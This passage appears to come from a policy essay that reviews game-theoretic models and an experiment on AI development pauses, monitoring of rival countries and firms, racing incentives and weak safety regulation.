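In the full example the follower's research also speeds up as its models improve, and it needs 12 months to close its six-month gap.

During the pause G stays the same, so a comparison of the two countries' known models would show no change, but a rises. Gan assumes that each country's computing power doubles every six months and that, because of diminishing returns, its research capacity doubles every year. A secret programme that starts in month 12 therefore has twice the research capacity of one that starts on the first day. It would catch the leader in 8.61 months, and one that starts in month 24 would take 5.74 months.

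In this model, the response window is the catch-up time minus any time the leader needs to restart its own programme. The window opens when the cheating begins, so it has to cover both detection and response. If the leader discovers the cheating in time, it resumes development and the two countries race. Otherwise the follower gets ahead and takes the strategic advantage.

In the example, each country receives 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats successfully. With a detection chance of p, cheating yields 3.2 − 2.2p on average, so compliance is at least as good once p reaches about 32%. If monitoring would discover a secret programme m times a month on average, the chance of at least one discovery in a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32% when mw is 0.383. Halving the window therefore doubles the discovery rate needed to deter cheating.

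That monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m. Cooperating instead of racing raises a country's payoff by 1.5, so it will accept an m of at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only while the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (discoveries per month) | Payoff after paying for it | Better than racing (1.0)? |
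|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | No |

The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring would still deter cheating, but each country would rather race than pay for it. In Powell's account of war, a shift in power between the two sides causes the breakdown. In this model, the agreement could fail even if neither country had cheated and the visible gap between them had not changed.

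Even while it lasts, the agreement gives limited protection. A 32% chance of detection makes cheating unattractive, but 68% of attempts would still succeed. To cut that share to 10% at the start of the pause, the countries would need about 0.19 discoveries a month, more than three times the rate either country would pay for.

### What would move the date

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
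|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and relies only on its own research | Never supportable |

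Cooperation becomes more valuable when the follower does as much safety research as the leader. In Gan's simulation, this lowers the chance of catastrophe with a 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%. Cutting the risk in the game by the same proportion makes each country less tempted to cheat and willing to pay more for monitoring.

If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation doesn't fail at month 31.8. By then, too little of the pause remains for the follower to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule, so the game no longer applies.

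All these dates are illustrative. Gan acknowledges having no evidence for the values that governments place on survival and strategic control, and also chose the monitoring cost. Other inputs give very different results. The main example puts the chance that a race ends in catastrophe at 40%, but the simulation behind it puts it at 80%. At 80%, a leader that discovered cheating would at first rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart isn't credible. Cooperation can then be sustained only between month 6.1, when safety research has made a race less deadly, and month 10.4. If the risk of catastrophe is 28%, cooperation can be sustained for about three days.

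The model also treats being overtaken as a defeat. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader, but the leader restarts in month 36 and still reaches the most advanced level first. The dates therefore matter only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. The direction of change is more reliable than any date, because the response window shrinks whenever computing power grows while a pause freezes capabilities. Cheaper monitoring could offset this, but the parties can't count on it when they sign an agreement.

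### From countries to developers and regulators

A regulator responds to a breach with an order, a fine or a blocked release rather than by restarting an AI programme of its own, so its speed depends on legal procedure. The window can still shrink, because a developer that adds data centres during a pause can resume faster than it could have on the first day. A two-month court case would use up a sixth of a 12-month window but more than a third of a 5.74-month one.

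The condition that inspections cost less than the developer gains from cooperating applies mainly to voluntary arrangements, such as METR's access to Anthropic. If a statute requires the inspections, the regulator needs enough staff and money to carry them out, but their cost can exceed that gain.

An agreement between two developers is closer to Gan's original two-country game, but the leading developers are more evenly matched than the countries in it. Between exact equals, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead at once, so the agreement depends on how large a lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead is equivalent to 12 months of full-speed progress at the start of the race, cooperation can be sustained for 12.4 months. If six months' worth is enough, cooperation can't start unless monitoring gets cheaper. Amodei observes that the leading American developers are rarely more than a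 few months apart. This makes it harder to detect cheating in time, but it is mildly reassuring about the stakes, since none of those small leads has yet been decisive.

### When profit-seeking firms would slow down

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* whether two firms that care only about profit might hold back without a treaty. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pacing means advancing no faster than g.

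In the simplest case, the disaster risk is a constant rate λ whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. Let α measure how fast a firm's profits grow with its own capability, and β how fast they fall as its rival improves. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), so both prefer pacing together when λ is larger than this. A leader whose rival is certain to keep racing loses more growth by slowing down, (1 − g)α, so the risk must be correspondingly higher before slowing makes sense.

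With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the firms race. Above 1, pacing is stable, and a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between the two, the firms might either race or pace. For example, at a risk of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm per unit of its current profit and racing is worth 0.34, but neither firm gains by slowing down if it expects the other to race. In this middle range, an agreement could move the firms from racing to pacing just by changing what each expects the other to do.

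In Gan's game, a country always does better by advancing unless monitoring deters it, and a very high risk of catastrophe can weaken deterrence because the threat to restart is then not credible. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a higher risk favours restraint because neither firm can profit after a disaster. Faster safety research also favours restraint. If g rises to 0.9, the thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so firms would pace themselves at much lower levels of danger.

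Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a rival sees a firm's new model only when it is deployed, after a lag of L, the firm can race in secret and build a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival responds. With the same numbers, pacing holds for a lag of up to 0.61 time units when the disaster risk is 0.9, but only 0.09 when it is 0.6. Firms that see less danger therefore need to learn about each other's internal models much sooner for pacing to hold. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the lag, although a rival would learn only what the evaluator was free to disclose.

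The firms in this model agree about the size of the risk, and a disaster hurts them equally. Real executives disagree about that risk, and the one who sees the least danger has the most reason to race. The model also includes only two firms. If a third firm stayed out of the arrangement and pushed ahead of safety knowledge, the others would face the risk of disaster no matter how carefully they paced themselves.

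### A race between 338 people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a much simpler race. They paired participants online and asked each to run a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, and tied players split the prize.

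A winner, or a player who tied, could suffer a setback that wiped out their earnings. The risk increased the more often they had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The payoffs created a strong temptation to choose unsafe. Over a nine-round race, the expected length, two players who always chose safe would earn about 59 each. If one of them chose unsafe once, that player would win outright and expect about 99, even in the 90% group, where one unsafe round in nine carries a risk of only 10%. If both always chose unsafe in that group, each would expect about 7.

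The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and their main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Their two main preregistered predictions were that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that a participant's general attitude to risk, measured with a separate gambling task, would predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. Unsafe play was almost equally common at 60% and 90%. The researchers added the 10% group later, and it differed significantly from the other two, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction of the difference.

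Their more interesting findings came from analysis they had not planned in advance. In a simple version of the regression, the odds that a participant would choose unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if a rival had done so in the previous round. Participants who chose unsafe in the first round also tended to do so later.

The copying effect may be smaller than this suggests. In a regression that allowed some pairs to be more aggressive than others throughout, the estimate was less than half as large as in the comparable main regression and narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.057). Fernández Domingos and Han describe these results as associations, not proof that one choice caused the next.

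The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one full regression (p = 0.048) and not significant in a very similar one (p = 0.113). For participants who had just chosen unsafe, the estimate was the reverse, with those who were ahead more likely to choose unsafe again.

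The experiment also didn't vary the amount of competition, so it can't show that people would have been more careful without a rival. Each player risked only their own earnings, whereas an AI accident could harm rivals and the public. Still, the results fit the idea that one developer's visible retreat makes others more likely to retreat, which is also how competitor clauses are supposed to work.

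### How a weak rule can reduce safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) gives an example of how a rule can do harm by being too weak. In it, a developer builds a general-purpose model and a specialist then adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. The two companies share revenue as partners, so the example describes a supply chain and not a race.

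Suppose the developer brings the product to a safety level of x, at a cost of x², and the specialist raises it to y, at a cost of (y − x)². Revenue equals y, so customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies split the revenue equally. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either company.

| Minimum safety level | Developer's contribution | Specialist's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
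|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without regulation, the developer invests in safety partly because the specialist won't do all of it. If a rule sets a minimum of 0.49 for the specialist, the developer can invest nothing, knowing that the specialist must do all the work and will still make a tiny profit. The product is then slightly less safe than it was without the rule. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 for the specialist alone reduces safety, by up to a quarter. A minimum at or above the unregulated level can't reduce safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak minimum will reduce safety whenever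 both companies receive a share of the revenue.

In the last row, regulation works as a commitment device, which makes a promise believable by removing the option to break it. Both companies would earn more if both invested 0.5, but the specialist acts last and would earn more still by cutting its contribution to 0.25. Minimum levels for both companies prevent this cut, doubling safety and raising both profits. If the rule binds only the developer, safety improves but the developer earns less than without regulation, so it has a commercial reason to ask for rules that bind the specialist too.

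The model assumes the regulator can measure safety exactly and always enforce the minimum. It also assumes customers pay for safety, which is plausible for a medical tool but much less so for precautions against a pandemic. A weak rule backfires in the model only if one company can leave work for the other. Rival developers don't divide up the work on one product, so a weak rule for one of them wouldn't reduce safety in quite this way.

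### Review dates, monitoring and coverage

Gan's model suggests that during a long pause, the time allowed for detecting a secret programme must shorten on a schedule. Inspectors who could find one within ten months would be fast enough at the start of the example but too slow after a year. The more evenly matched the parties are, the earlier the first review of the time limit has to come. Shortening the limit matters much less over the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants developers to wait before using a new model for research, because research capacity would grow by less than a fifth in that time.

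A review of an agreement should cover perceived risk as well as growth in computing power. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms stop pacing themselves if the risk they perceive falls below the lower threshold. Reassuring test results could therefore weaken an agreement even if rivals were no closer to catching up. The parties would need to check whether the results were good because AI had become safer or because the agreement had limited the most dangerous uses of AI.

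Faster detection supports restraint in both economic models, but the experiment suggests that visibility alone doesn't ensure it. Participants could see their rival's last choice, accumulated risk and position, but still often chose the unsafe option. One likely reason is that players could punish a rival only by playing unsafe themselves, and each player's risk of a setback affected only that player. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model share the disaster, so they have more reason to respond to what they see with restraint. A developer that doesn't believe in a shared danger would probably need to face penalties as well as inspections.

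Gan's model includes the resources that monitoring uses but leaves out the secrets it may reveal, which were Coe and Vaynman's main concern. Developers that want to protect their methods would accept less monitoring than the model implies, so an agreement between them would end sooner.

Rules that bind only one rival can also increase danger, depending on when they slow it down. Gan simulated rules for the leading country alone, while the follower raced. A monthly ceiling on risk reduced the chance of catastrophe from the leader's AI, considered alone, from 75% to 65%, but raised the global chance from 80% to 97%. The ceiling slowed the leader most near the end, when AI was most dangerous, and let the follower almost catch up. Another rule fixed the leader's capability research at 5% of its computing power and safety research at 25% throughout, and cut the global risk to 41%.

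These figures assume that the danger ends once the first country reaches the most advanced level. If both countries continue until they reach that level, the risk is 99% with no rule and 86% under the better rule. A one-sided rule can therefore help, but much less if the follower remains dangerous after the leader has finished.

None of these studies covers an agreement that only some rivals join, which is the usual situation in AI. The White House Accord, which no Chinese developer has signed, doesn't require anyone to slow down, so it avoids the problem with the risk ceiling. If its signatories later added a speed limit, they would have to decide whether to apply it throughout development or only near the most dangerous thresholds, where most safety frameworks now set their strictest requirements.
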